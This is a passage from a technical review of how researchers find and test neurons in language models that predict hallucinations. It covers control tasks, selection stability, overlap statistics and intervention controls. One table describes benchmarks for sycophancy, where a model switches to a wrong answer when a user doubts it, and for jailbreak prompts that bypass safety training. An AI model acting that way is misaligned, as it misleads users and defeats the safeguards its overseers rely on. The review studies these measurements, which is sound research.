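A control task instead measures how well a probe can do by recognising individual inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks for probes that predict a word's part of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word appeared. For instance, "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence and "runs" as an adjective. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each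 word and memorise its label.

Unlike ordinary shuffling, a control task gives a word the same random label every time it occurs. Shuffling would give "dog" unrelated labels in different sentences, so memorising them would not help on test data. In a control task, a probe that memorises the label for "dog" in training also gets it right in new sentences. The highest expected accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus chance performance on the rest.

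Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model older than BERT. The table gives their results in per cent, with selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
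| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes label parts of speech almost equally well, but the large neural network can also memorise nearly any label for a word. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Cutting the network to ten hidden units reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random inputs and units during training, did not reliably help.

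Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer reached 96.6% accuracy, and an untrained network that processed the same word vectors reached 96.3%. Their selectivity was further apart, at 31.4 points for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied much more on word identity in the untrained network.

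Later papers calculate selectivity differently. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) uses Hewitt and Liang's term, but shuffles labels across texts and divides the difference in accuracy by the control accuracy. With this formula, a probe with 90% accuracy has a selectivity of 0.8 if the control scores 50% and 8 if it scores 10%, so tasks with more classes tend to get higher values. In *Refit the Probe*, control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, where chance is 0.5. This confirms that the probes find no signal in unrelated labels, but doesn't show that they would be unable to memorise consistent ones.

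A hallucination study could build a control task by giving each subject area a random label, so that all history questions count as "false" and all chemistry questions as "true". If the probe predicts these labels well on new questions, it can recognise the subject, and it could therefore predict the real labels partly by learning which subjects the model often gets wrong. High control accuracy doesn't prove that the probe uses this shortcut on the real labels.

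### Separating the ranking from the probe

Even with clean data splits, a probe can make its own ranking look good, or a powerful probe can make up for a poor ranking. Antverg and Belinkov studied this problem in 2021 using multilingual BERT and XLM-R, which are much smaller than the models in current hallucination research. They treated each of a layer's 768 outputs as a neuron and tested layers 2, 7 and 12. The data came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences annotated for grammar, and covered nine languages and 13 attributes, such as tense and gender.

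They compared three ways of ranking neurons:

- **Linear:** train a linear classifier on all the neurons and rank them by the average size of their weights.
- **Gaussian:** assume that each neuron's values follow a normal distribution, then add neurons one at a time, each time taking the one that most improves the classifier.
- **Probeless:** rank neurons by how far their average values differ between labels, with no classifier.

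These, their reversed versions and a random ranking make up the seven rankings mentioned earlier. The two probes come from the first two methods, and each probe received up to 150 neurons.

The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate than the linear probe, whatever the ranking. It did significantly better on six of the seven rankings with ten neurons, and on five with 50 or 150 neurons. This explains some of the cases mentioned earlier, in which one probe did better with random or reversed rankings than the other did with its best neurons. In the rest, the linear probe did better because the Gaussian probe failed, sometimes scoring below the majority-class baseline. Few of the useful neurons in those cases had normally distributed values.

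Selectivity helped explain the Gaussian probe's success. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear probe with every ranking, which suggests that it memorised more words. It did unusually well on most of the part-of-speech tasks. Antverg and Belinkov point out that these tasks contain many function words, such as pronouns, whose labels are easy to memorise.

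The linear probe did not always do best with its own ranking. It was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking when it used few neurons, and with its own ranking when it used more. Redundancy may partly explain this. The Gaussian method selects each neuron for what it adds to those already chosen, so it should avoid near-copies at first, whereas a ranking by weights doesn't account for overlap.

Later hallucination studies kept part of this design but mostly omitted control tasks. Derogar Odolou and colleagues and *Readable but Not Controllable* both rank neurons without a probe, then train the same kind of probe on selected and random sets. The NeuroActiSep score is close to the Probeless ranking, since both use the difference between class averages. Its layer-matched comparison uses 250 random draws instead of a single random ranking. Neither study reports a control task, and Cavus and colleagues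 cite Hewitt and Liang's warning about memorisation but don't include one among their five diagnostic tests.

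## Does beating the baselines show that the information sits in these neurons?

A selected set of neurons that beats the baselines predicts the label better than most sets of its size. Other sets may do as well, and the selected one may fail on new kinds of data. Reports of "hallucination neurons" can involve four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
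|---|---|
| The set predicts the label | a majority-class predictor, scored on new examples |
| It does better than chance selection | random sets of the same size |
| No other set would do as well | a new search that excludes the selected neurons |
| It works beyond the data used to find it | tests on other datasets and tasks |

The baselines cover only the first two rows. Beating random sets is little evidence that the selected set is unique, because a network contains so many sets. Gemma 3 4B has about $7\times10^{48}$ sets of ten neurons. Even if a selected set beat 99.9% of them, about $7\times10^{45}$ would do at least as well.

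A more direct test is to remove the selected neurons and search again. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe may leave out important neurons that are redundant in the dataset, so finding them all requires repeatedly selecting and removing neurons. If the next search produces an equally good probe, the original set was not unique.

### Diagnostics on Gemma

Cavus and colleagues did not repeat the search in this way, but they ran several checks that took less compute on Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. They used 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. Like Gao and colleagues, they kept only the questions the model always got right or always got wrong. But they counted refusals as wrong answers, so the selected neurons may partly signal refusal.

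The protocol has five diagnostics. One compares interventions, and another compares selections between datasets. The table shows the other three for Gemma 3 4B, with the threshold at which each result becomes a concern.

| Measure | Cause for concern | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7, in either direction, with an unselected one | more than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
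| Average overlap between selections from resampled training data (Jaccard index) | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of selected neurons that are also among the largest weights of an L2-penalised probe | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

All nine results miss their thresholds, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons are predictive but not uniquely localised. They call the thresholds "empirical guidelines" rather than principled limits. BioASQ misses the stability threshold by only 0.01, so the size of each result is more informative than whether it passes.

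The finding that 19 of the 22 selected neurons are correlated with another neuron is hard to interpret without its own baseline. Each selected neuron has nearly 350,000 possible partners, and Cavus and colleagues did not count how many randomly chosen neurons have a partner with a correlation above 0.7. CETT also divides the contribution of every neuron in a layer by the same number, the length of the block's output, which can make the scores of unrelated neurons rise and fall together.

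A correlated partner doesn't necessarily predict the label either. If a selected neuron has a correlation $\rho$ with the label and $r$ with its partner, the partner is certain to correlate with the label only when

$$r^2 + \rho^2 > 1$$

If a selected neuron and its closest partner correlate at $r = 0.7$, the selected neuron's own correlation with the label would have to exceed 0.71 to guarantee that the partner also correlates positively with the label. That is very high for a single neuron. At $r = 0.973$, the highest correlation between neurons in the study, the threshold falls to about 0.23. Researchers could settle whether the partners carry the same information by replacing each selected neuron with its closest partner and training a new probe.

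### Why an L1 penalty picks one of several similar neurons

Suppose two neurons are identical and a probe gives them weights $a$ and $b$. Its predictions depend only on the sum $a+b$. If the best sum is 1, the L1 penalty is the same for every way of dividing it between two weights that are not negative:

$$\lambda(|a|+|b|) = \lambda$$

If two neurons have identical activations, a probe can use either one or both equally well. For a given total weight $a+b$, an L2 penalty, $\lambda(a^2+b^2)$, is lowest when the two weights are equal, so it spreads the weight over both neurons. Real neurons are never quite identical, and small chance differences in the training data can decide which one an L1-penalised probe keeps.

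Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this for the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. In their example, two features are equally noisy copies of one hidden variable, and a third feature carries a separate, weaker signal. As the penalty is relaxed, one of the copies enters the model, and either is equally likely to be the one that does. With high probability, the third feature then enters before the other copy. The theorem covers copies that become more alike as the dataset grows. Hallucination probes use logistic regression, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy.

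Redundancy also explains why the L1 and L2 selections share so few neurons. If a signal has ten near-copies, an L2-penalised probe gives each about a tenth of the weight, and all ten may drop out of the top of the ranking. Low overlap is therefore a sign of redundancy, but it doesn't mean either selection predicts badly.

### What the Jaccard index measures

The Jaccard index is the measure of overlap used earlier to compare ranking methods, the number of members in both sets divided by the number in either:

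$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If one run selects neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another selects 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of six distinct neurons, so $J = 0.33$, even though half of each set is shared. For sets of equal size, the shared fraction of each set is $2J/(1+J)$. Gemma's values of 0.45 to 0.69 therefore mean that two selections typically share about 62% to 82% of their neurons.

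Vaddi and Vaddi found similar agreement when they retrained each of their classifiers with five random seeds. The average Jaccard index over 60 experiments was 0.467, equivalent to sharing about 64% of the neurons.

Near-copies can make a selection look less stable than it is. Suppose the hallucination signal comes from eight pairs of interchangeable neurons, and every run picks one neuron from each pair. Two runs would agree on about four of the eight, for an index of 0.33, although both had found all eight parts of the signal. Faletto and Bien recommend grouping correlated features and counting how often a run selects any member of a group. Comparing groups of neurons would better show whether the signal is stable.

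Shared training data can increase the agreement between neuron selections. Two bootstrap resamples have about 63% of their distinct examples in common, and two training sets from the same five-fold split have 75% in common. Because this overlap varies, Jaccard values from different resampling designs aren't directly comparable.

### Different neurons with almost the same score

*Readable but Not Controllable* gives a clear example of non-uniqueness. The researchers ranked the neurons of one layer by raw activation and by CETT. The two measures gave nearly the same detection performance, usually within 0.003 AUROC, but their top 50 lists shared only one to four neurons, depending on the model. Their top 500 lists shared about 45 to 70, while two random sets of 500 from such a layer would share about 17 to 23.

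Random sets of 500 neurons did almost as well in that study, which means that many different sets can carry the signal. The comparison also shows that even two deliberate searches on the same answers can find mostly different neurons.

Changing the token position had a similar effect. The study compared the top 50 neurons at the end of the prompt with the top 50 at the start of generation. The Jaccard index was between 0.004 and 0.032, compared with 0.001 to 0.004 for random sets. Even the highest value corresponds to only about three shared neurons. (The paper doesn't state whether both selections came from the same layer. If they didn't, a low overlap would be unsurprising.)

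The researchers then used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the activity of the top 500 neurons at the two positions. CKA is close to 1 when answers with similar activations at one position also have similar activations at the other. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.95, and the researchers concluded that different neurons carry the same hallucination signal at different positions.

The CKA scores support a weaker conclusion because CKA doesn't use the hallucination labels. It mostly reflects the directions in which activity varies most, and a single direction accounted for 48% to 77% of the variance in these models. As noted earlier, that direction may largely reflect which dataset a question came from. Without CKA scores for random neurons to compare against, a high score doesn't show that the selected neurons have anything special in common.

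### Testing on other datasets

Two studies seem to disagree about whether the probes generalize, but they differed greatly in how far the test data was from the training data. In the experiments of Vaddi and Vaddi, the average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a subject area to 0.563 across areas, and they concluded that each area has its own hallucination neurons. Cavus and colleagues tested six transfers between their three datasets and found AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868.

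| | Vaddi and Vaddi | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five, with 3 to 8 billion parameters | Gemma 3 4B |
| Tasks | trivia, legal holdings, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgement, code vulnerabilities | general, biomedical and web questions |
| Answer format | free text, multiple choice or category | free text |
| Source of the label | one answer | ten answers, all right or all wrong |
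| Average AUROC on the same dataset | 0.783 | 0.827 |
| Average AUROC on other datasets | 0.563 | 0.726 |

Vaddi and Vaddi changed the task and the answer format as well as the subject. They labelled both misjudging the sentiment of a financial sentence and inventing a fact as hallucination, although these are different kinds of error.

The best average transfers were from law to science (0.698) and from science to law (0.722). The researchers suggest that both areas depend on structured logical reasoning. But these were also the only two multiple-choice tasks, so the shared format may explain the transfer. A shared format is not always enough, since moral judgement and code vulnerability transferred poorly even though both require a choice between two answers. However, the code probe reached only 0.585 on its own task, so it had little signal to transfer.

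Results from *Readable but Not Controllable* suggest that probes can fail to transfer even within one subject. AUROC averaged 0.770 across its four models when a probe was tested on the medical dataset it was trained on, and 0.590 when it was tested on another medical dataset. The average was 0.665 for transfers between the two exam datasets or between the two PubMedQA datasets, and 0.553 for transfers between an exam dataset and a PubMedQA dataset. The type of question seems to affect transfer a lot, so a change of subject may explain less of the drop than Vaddi and Vaddi propose.

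Their averages are also much more reliable than the results for individual pairs of tasks, which had only 26 to 264 test answers each. For Llama-3.1-8B on financial sentiment, they report an AUROC of 0.890 in one table and 0.662 in another. The two tables' averages across all 30 combinations of model and task are nearly the same, at 0.783 and 0.793.

Some transfers scored well below chance. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that neurons which predict hallucination in one area can predict correct answers in another. With 66 test answers, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a low score. But the probe might just detect which of the two possible answers the model gave. If the model's mistakes were mostly "yes" in the code task and mostly "no" in the moral task, a probe that had learned to flag "yes" would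 rank the moral answers backwards.

### Transfer of a probe and transfer of its neurons

A probe consists of neurons, weights and a cutoff. Vaddi and Vaddi kept both the neurons and the weights when they changed tasks. A low AUROC could therefore mean that the neurons carried no signal on the new task, or that they carried a signal that needed different weights. They did not measure how much the neurons selected for different tasks overlapped, so their results don't establish that the tasks use different neurons.

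Two probes can share no neurons and still detect the same thing, because separate neurons can respond to it. Cavus and colleagues found no overlap between the neurons selected on BioASQ and those selected on NQ-Open, but the NQ-Open probe had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ.

Researchers can test the neurons themselves by keeping the selected set, training new weights on the target dataset and comparing the result with random sets trained the same way. Derogar Odolou and colleagues used this design when they found that selected neurons beat layer-matched random ones on TriviaQA. The transfer results in the other three studies include no random sets, so they don't show whether selected neurons transfer better or worse than random ones. The probe that Seo and colleagues trained on whole hidden states also did much worse on new subjects, so a large drop is not specific to selected neurons.

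A comparison should also allow for differences in difficulty between datasets. The TriviaQA probe of Cavus and colleagues scored 0.868 on BioASQ, compared with 0.969 for a probe trained on BioASQ. Transfer was therefore imperfect, even though the TriviaQA probe scored higher on BioASQ than on TriviaQA itself (0.811).

### Can four shared neurons be a coincidence?

The ten neurons selected on TriviaQA and the eight selected on BioASQ had four members in common, a Jaccard index of 0.286. Cavus and colleagues assessed this overlap with a hypergeometric test. If one set has $K$ neurons and the other is a random draw of $k$ from a network of $N$, the probability of exactly $s$ shared neurons is

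$$P(X=s) = \frac{\binom{K}{s}\binom{N-K}{k-s}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

With $N = 348{,}160$, the expected overlap is 0.0002 neurons, and the probability of four or more shared neurons is $2.4\times10^{-17}$, so the selections clearly have something in common. However, the test assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be selected, and a selection method can favor some neurons even when there is no hallucination signal.

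Like the L2 penalty discussed earlier, an L1 penalty favours neurons whose values vary widely unless researchers standardise the features. Searches on two datasets may therefore pick the same highly variable neurons. Cavus and colleagues don't mention standardising their features. Searches may also concentrate on the same few layers. The next table shows how the p-value changes if both searches in effect choose from a smaller pool of neurons.

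| Neurons in the pool | Probability of four or more shared neurons |
|---|---|
| 348,160 (whole network) | $2.4\times10^{-17}$ |
| 10,240 (one layer) | $3.2\times10^{-11}$ |
| 1,000 | $3.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| 100 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.04 |

An uneven spread of the selected neurons across layers cannot alone explain the overlap. Even if every selected neuron came from one layer, the probability of this much overlap by chance would still be tiny. The result would become borderline only if the neurons were drawn from a pool of about 50.

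Correlated neurons are a separate problem, because the test treats the four matches as nearly independent. For example, if several neurons respond to the length of the answer, they could all end up in both selections for that one reason. If one match leads to the others, the probability of at least one shared neuron, $2.3\times10^{-4}$, is a fairer guide. The L1 penalty limits this effect by dropping near-copies, but it can also hide a shared signal if each search keeps a different copy.

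A better comparison would repeatedly shuffle the labels in both datasets, rerun both searches and count the shared neurons. This would preserve the layers, the correlations and the differences in variance. If the searches with the real labels shared more neurons than nearly all the shuffled ones, the extra overlap would have to come from the labels. The labels might still reflect something other than falsehood, such as refusal.

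One neuron, number 4146 in layer 16, also appeared in MedGemma's BioASQ selection. The two comparisons are not independent, though, because MedGemma is a further-trained version of Gemma and both comparisons involve Gemma's TriviaQA selection and questions from BioASQ. No neuron appeared in all three of Gemma's selections.

### A useful set need not be unique

Someone who wants a detector that needs little compute may not care whether other neurons would work equally well. The chosen set has to predict accurately on new data, and it helps if repeated searches find roughly the same neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, found such a set for a different task, telling human writing from text generated by language models. They count as neurons the 9,216 outputs of BERT's 12 layers at the special token that starts the text.

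For each of six text generators, an L1-penalised probe was trained 15 times on different splits of 7,500 examples. The average Jaccard index between the sets of neurons selected in different runs was 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the generator. For each generator, between 45 and 62 neurons were selected in at least 80% of the runs. Probes trained on only these neurons were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for probes trained on all 9,216.

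Stable selections were easier to get in Blicharz and Grunwald's searches than in those of Cavus and colleagues, because there were far fewer neurons to choose from and the training sets overlapped more. Blicharz and Grunwald had also chosen the penalty and the sample size to make the least stable generator's selections agree as much as possible. Still, the result shows that an L1 penalty does not always produce unstable sets.

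The stable sets for different generators had an average Jaccard index of 0.073, about 24 times what uniform random draws would give. For the four instruction-tuned generators, 30% to 36% of the stable neurons were in BERT's last layer, a concentration that the uniform baseline doesn't account for. A rough calculation that includes it nearly doubles the overlap expected by chance between two of these generators. The observed overlap for such pairs was 27 to 86 times the uniform expectation, so most of the excess remains. Part of this excess may arise because the human-written texts in all six tasks come from the same collection.

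Blicharz and Grunwald also tested the selected neurons on generators from families that were not used in selection or training. Probes on 91 to 125 neurons were 76.3% to 93.7% accurate, which they describe as 86% to 94% of the accuracy of probes on all the neurons. This ratio overstates how much the selected neurons retain, because guessing would already give 50% on balanced data. They keep about 68% to 88% of the full probes' advantage over guessing. This is good enough to be useful, but the transfer results include no random sets of the same size, so other neurons might have done as well. Blicharz and Grunwald call their selection "one sufficient subspace among others".

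## Does beating the baselines show that the model uses these neurons?

Beating the baselines does not show that the model uses these neurons, because a probe can read a signal from neurons that have no influence on the model's answer. To test whether the model uses them, researchers have to change the neurons' activity and check whether the output changes more than when they change random neurons in the same way.

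### Why a readable signal may have no effect

A neuron affects the rest of the network only through $z_j w_j$, the vector it adds to the residual stream. Let $m$ measure the model's output, for example as the logit of the true answer minus the logit of a false one. Let $g$ be the gradient of $m$ with respect to the residual stream, which is the direction in which a small push raises $m$ fastest. A small change $\Delta z_j$ in the neuron's activation then changes the output by about

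$$\Delta m \approx \Delta z_j\,(w_j\cdot g)$$

A probe is trained on $z_j$ and the labels, so it doesn't measure $w_j\cdot g$. Suppose neuron A's activation is 2 units higher on false answers than on true ones, but its output vector is at right angles to $g$. Neuron B's activation is only 0.2 units higher, but $w_B\cdot g = 1$. If both are equally noisy, A is a much better detector, but only B has a direct effect on the answer.

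A neuron can predict a model's errors without causing them if its activity and the errors have a common cause. For example, a neuron may respond to an obscure subject, and the model may get a question about that subject wrong because it never learned the fact. The neuron's activity then predicts the error, but silencing the neuron won't correct the answer because the model still lacks the fact.

A neuron with the same activation on every answer is useless to a probe, but the model may fail without it.

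### What a random control has to match

The usual intervention multiplies the activations of a set $S$ by a factor $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=0$ silences the neurons, and $\alpha=2$ doubles their activity. Within one layer, this changes the feed-forward block's output by

$$\Delta h = (\alpha-1)\sum_{j\in S} z_j w_j$$

Mean ablation instead replaces each activation with its average over a dataset. This removes what is specific to the current input but keeps a typical level of activity.

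Any change to a network's activity can alter its behaviour, so interventions need random neurons as a control too. The random neurons should come from the same layers as the neurons being tested, because a change in an early layer passes through more layers. They should also produce a $\Delta h$ of about the same length, because most neurons contribute little on any given input and silencing a few random ones may hardly disturb the network.

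For example, suppose the selected neurons' combined contribution has 3% of the length of the block's output, and a random set's has 1%. Silencing the selected set is three times as large a disturbance, so it could have more effect even if the neurons had nothing to do with hallucination. Researchers could match a doubling of the selected set by multiplying the random set by 4, since $(4-1)\times1\% = (2-1)\times3\%$. Matching silencing requires random neurons with larger contributions, because silencing cannot remove more activity than a neuron has.

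### H-Neurons and over-compliance

Gao and colleagues scaled their selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in six models. They hypothesized that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety, and tested this on four benchmarks. They didn't measure hallucination directly. The last column of the table is a guess at what would happen if the intervention only damaged the model.

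| Benchmark | Situation | What counts as compliance | Likely effect of general damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | a question with a false premise | answering without correcting the premise | more compliance |
| FaithEval | a passage containing invented facts | choosing the answer the passage supports | less compliance |
| Sycophancy | a user doubts a correct answer | switching to a wrong answer | more compliance |
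| Jailbreak | a harmful request in a prompt designed to bypass safety training | giving harmful information | unclear |

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of $\alpha$, compliance rose over the whole range by about 9 points for the smaller models and 7 for the larger ones.

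However, Gao and colleagues include random neurons only in their detection table and report no results for scaling them. The experiment therefore shows that scaling the selected neurons changes behaviour, but not that scaling other neurons would change it less. General damage to the model could explain some of the increases under amplification, but it doesn't explain the increase on FaithEval well, because that test requires the model to read and follow a passage.

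The curves also had dips. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, sycophancy rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong scaling pushes the model's internal features outside their normal range. Sampling noise may also contribute, at least on Jailbreak, where a rate near 50% measured on 390 test cases has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

They also show mathematically that a neuron's CETT score grows roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, and take this to confirm that $\alpha$ controls the neuron's "functional importance". But CETT measures only the length of a neuron's contribution, and the effect on the output also depends on the contribution's direction.

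Gao and colleagues chose their penalty in a way that favoured neuron sets whose suppression does little damage on TriviaQA. For a fair control, random sets should go through the same screening.

### An accuracy drop that random neurons partly reproduce

Cavus and colleagues included random neurons, with the same number from each layer as the selected set, but did not match the size of the change. They ran 500 held-out questions per condition with five random seeds. The table shows the share of correct answers. The differences are calculated from their results, assuming the random neurons were also silenced.

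| | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons silenced | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons | 0.482 | 0.504 |
| Selected silenced minus no intervention | −0.024 | −0.009 |
| Random minus no intervention | −0.014 | +0.018 |
| Selected silenced minus random | −0.010 | −0.027 |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that silencing the selected neurons reduces accuracy in a way that silencing random neurons does not. On TriviaQA, however, silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, only 1.0 point more than the 1.4 points lost by silencing random ones. On BioASQ, silencing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as silencing the selected ones lowered it. Silencing arbitrary neurons can therefore change accuracy by more than the effect they attribute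 to the selected neurons.

Significance was assessed with a McNemar test, which takes the questions whose results differ between two conditions and checks whether they favour one condition more often than expected by chance. The reported p-values, below 0.001 for TriviaQA and 0.026 for BioASQ, are for silencing the selected neurons versus no intervention, so they don't show whether the remaining difference from random neurons is significant.

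The right test compares the two interventions with each other. Let $n_S$ be the number of questions the model answers correctly only with the selected neurons silenced, and $n_R$ the number it answers correctly only with the random neurons silenced. If the interventions are equally harmful, each of these questions is equally likely to fall in either group:

$$n_S \sim \text{Binomial}\left(n_S+n_R,\ \tfrac12\right)$$

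On TriviaQA, a difference of 1.0 point is five questions in 500. Even in the clearest possible case, $n_R=5$ and $n_S=0$, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.06. Pooling all 2,500 answers from the five seeds gives a difference of 25 answers, which would be significant only if the two conditions differed on fewer than about 160 answers. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many answers the conditions differed on.

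They probably pooled the answers from all five seeds in their own test, because a loss of 0.9 points on BioASQ is only four or five questions in 500, too few to give an exact p-value of 0.026. If the seeds reused the same questions, the pooled answers are not independent and the p-values are too small. A paired bootstrap that keeps each question's five answers together would avoid this.

The correct test might well be significant on BioASQ, where the difference is 2.7 points. But two-thirds of that difference comes from the rise with random neurons, so the result would depend heavily on which random neurons they drew. To show that the selected set is unusual, they would need to repeat the comparison with many random sets.

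The direction of the effect is also a problem for the idea that these neurons cause false answers. If they did, silencing them should raise accuracy and doubling them should lower it, but both changes lowered accuracy in both models, as a general disturbance might. Alternatively, silencing may have lowered accuracy by making the models refuse more often, since the scoring counts refusals as wrong. That would fit the over-compliance hypothesis, but Cavus and colleagues don't separate refusals from false answers. They acknowledge that they did not test general abilities, and so cannot rule out general damage.

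### Medical hallucinations that steering did not correct

*Readable but Not Controllable* tested whether the signal behind its successful medical probes could also reduce hallucination. It steered each model in three ways: by changing individual neurons, by moving activity along its first principal component, and by moving it along the difference between average activity for hallucinated and correct answers. It derived the directions from training data and tested them on the remaining 20%. The controls included random neurons, unrelated directions and an intervention of zero strength.

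| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Output swing, selected neurons | 0.012 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| Output swing, random neurons | 0.008 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| Selected minus random | 0.0042 | −0.0002 to 0.0096 |
| Change in log-odds of a correct answer per unit of steering strength | −0.0045 | −0.033 to 0.020 |

The swing is how much the output changes when the researchers intervene. Random neurons produce two-thirds of the selected neurons' swing, and the interval for the difference includes zero, so the selected neurons may have no more effect than random ones. The interval also includes 0.0096, which would make their effect more than twice that of random neurons, though both effects would still be small.

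Making the interventions stronger did not change how often the model was correct, and the paper argues from this that they were not simply too weak. For a model that is right half the time, the interval in the last row allows a change in accuracy of only −0.8 to +0.5 percentage points per unit of strength. But interventions that were too weak throughout the tested range would also produce a flat response. Testing an intervention of the same size that is known to alter answers would have been a useful check.

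It is also unclear which neurons the researchers changed. They describe these neurons as the ones with the highest CETT scores, which could mean the neurons whose scores best predict hallucination or those with the largest contributions. In the second case, the experiment would not test the neurons that work best for detection.

The researchers also compared targeted steering with the controls for all 16 combinations of model and dataset, using McNemar tests on the same questions. No difference was significant after Holm's correction. They warn that some of these tests had little power because the test data contained few hallucinations. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, produced 89 hallucinations on PubMedQA-artificial, so a 20% test split contains about 18. If steering corrected nine of them without causing new errors, and the control changed nothing, the exact p-value would be 0.004. The smallest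 of 16 p-values must be below about 0.003 to pass Holm's correction, so even this large improvement could go undetected.

The exam datasets provide better evidence. MedQA-USMLE has about 2,000 test answers per model, many of them hallucinated, and targeted steering showed no advantage there either.

These results are good evidence against using the tested interventions to correct medical answers, but they don't prove that the models don't use the signal. The experiments changed one layer at a time, mainly the layer best for detection. A redundant signal could survive in other neurons of that layer or in other layers, and the model could still use it. The paper leaves open whether interventions on several layers or on a whole subspace would work.

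### HONES and selective damage

HONES, by Wang, Hu and Jiang, gives much stronger evidence that a model uses the selected neurons. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two models that process images and text, on four tasks: answering questions about images, reading text in images, writing captions and matching images with captions.

The method first looks for important attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. It replaces each head's output with the average of the other heads' outputs and measures how much the model's performance falls. For every feed-forward neuron, it then calculates how much the neuron's output supports the correct answer $y$:

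$$c_j = z_j\,(w_j\cdot u_y)$$

Here $u_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that supports the words of the correct answer. The method disables each important head in turn and recalculates $c_j$. A neuron ranks highly if its support for the correct answer falls when those heads are disabled.

Wang, Hu and Jiang selected the top 1% of neurons using 7,000 images and tested them on 3,000 others. The table shows the relative percentage drop in performance after masking different sets of neurons of the same size.

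| Neurons masked | LLaVA, image questions | LLaVA, average of four tasks | Qwen, image questions | Qwen, average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HONES | 27.30 | 18.38 | 36.50 | 21.91 |
| HONES with random attention heads | 9.70 | 6.88 | 13.00 | 11.56 |
| Highest mean activation | 6.82 | 8.89 | 22.05 | 12.02 |
| Random neurons | 0.85 | 1.21 | 2.45 | 1.97 |

Masking the HONES neurons did 15 times as much damage as masking random ones in LLaVA and 11 times as much in Qwen. But the random neurons came uniformly from all layers and were not matched by layer or by the size of the change. The neurons with the highest mean activation are a tougher control, because removing very active neurons should cause a larger disturbance. Masking the HONES neurons still clearly did more damage than every control, but only about twice as much as masking these highly active neurons, which suggests that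 uniform random sets exaggerate the advantage of HONES.

(The text-reading scores for the mean-activation ranking and two other activation-based rankings are identical in both models to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Without that task, HONES still does at least twice as much damage as the mean-activation ranking.)

The pattern of damage is better evidence than its size. Wang, Hu and Jiang also masked neurons that were in the top 1% for only one of the four tasks. These are the relative drops in LLaVA's performance, in per cent (negative numbers are improvements).

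| Neurons masked | Image questions | Reading text | Captions | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only important for image questions | 5.90 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| Only important for reading text | −0.50 | 6.50 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Only important for captions | 0.50 | −2.00 | 6.20 | −0.20 |
| Only important for matching | 0.30 | −2.30 | −2.70 | 2.72 |

Each group mainly harmed its own task, which general damage would not explain. Qwen showed the same pattern for three of the four groups, but the matching group reduced performance more on image questions (1.95%) than on matching (1.80%).

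They also trained a scaling factor for each neuron in a smaller group of important ones. This raised the average score modestly, from 0.572 to 0.595 for LLaVA and from 0.626 to 0.640 for Qwen. The same training on random neurons left both averages essentially unchanged. This is a particularly fair control because both groups were trained to improve the model.

### About 100 neurons for subject-verb agreement

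In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a set of neurons that could control whether Llama 3.1 8B predicts a singular or plural verb. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which take "are" and "is". Their output measure $m$ was the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the other form.

They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient of $m$ with respect to that activation. Their best method calculates this gradient in a simplified version of the model that replaces the non-linear steps with linear approximations. All final tests used the original model. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to select neurons and 40 others to test them.

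The tests measured whether the selected set $C$ was sufficient and whether the model needed it. For the first, they mean-ablated every neuron outside the set. For the second, they mean-ablated the set itself. They converted both results to the same scale:

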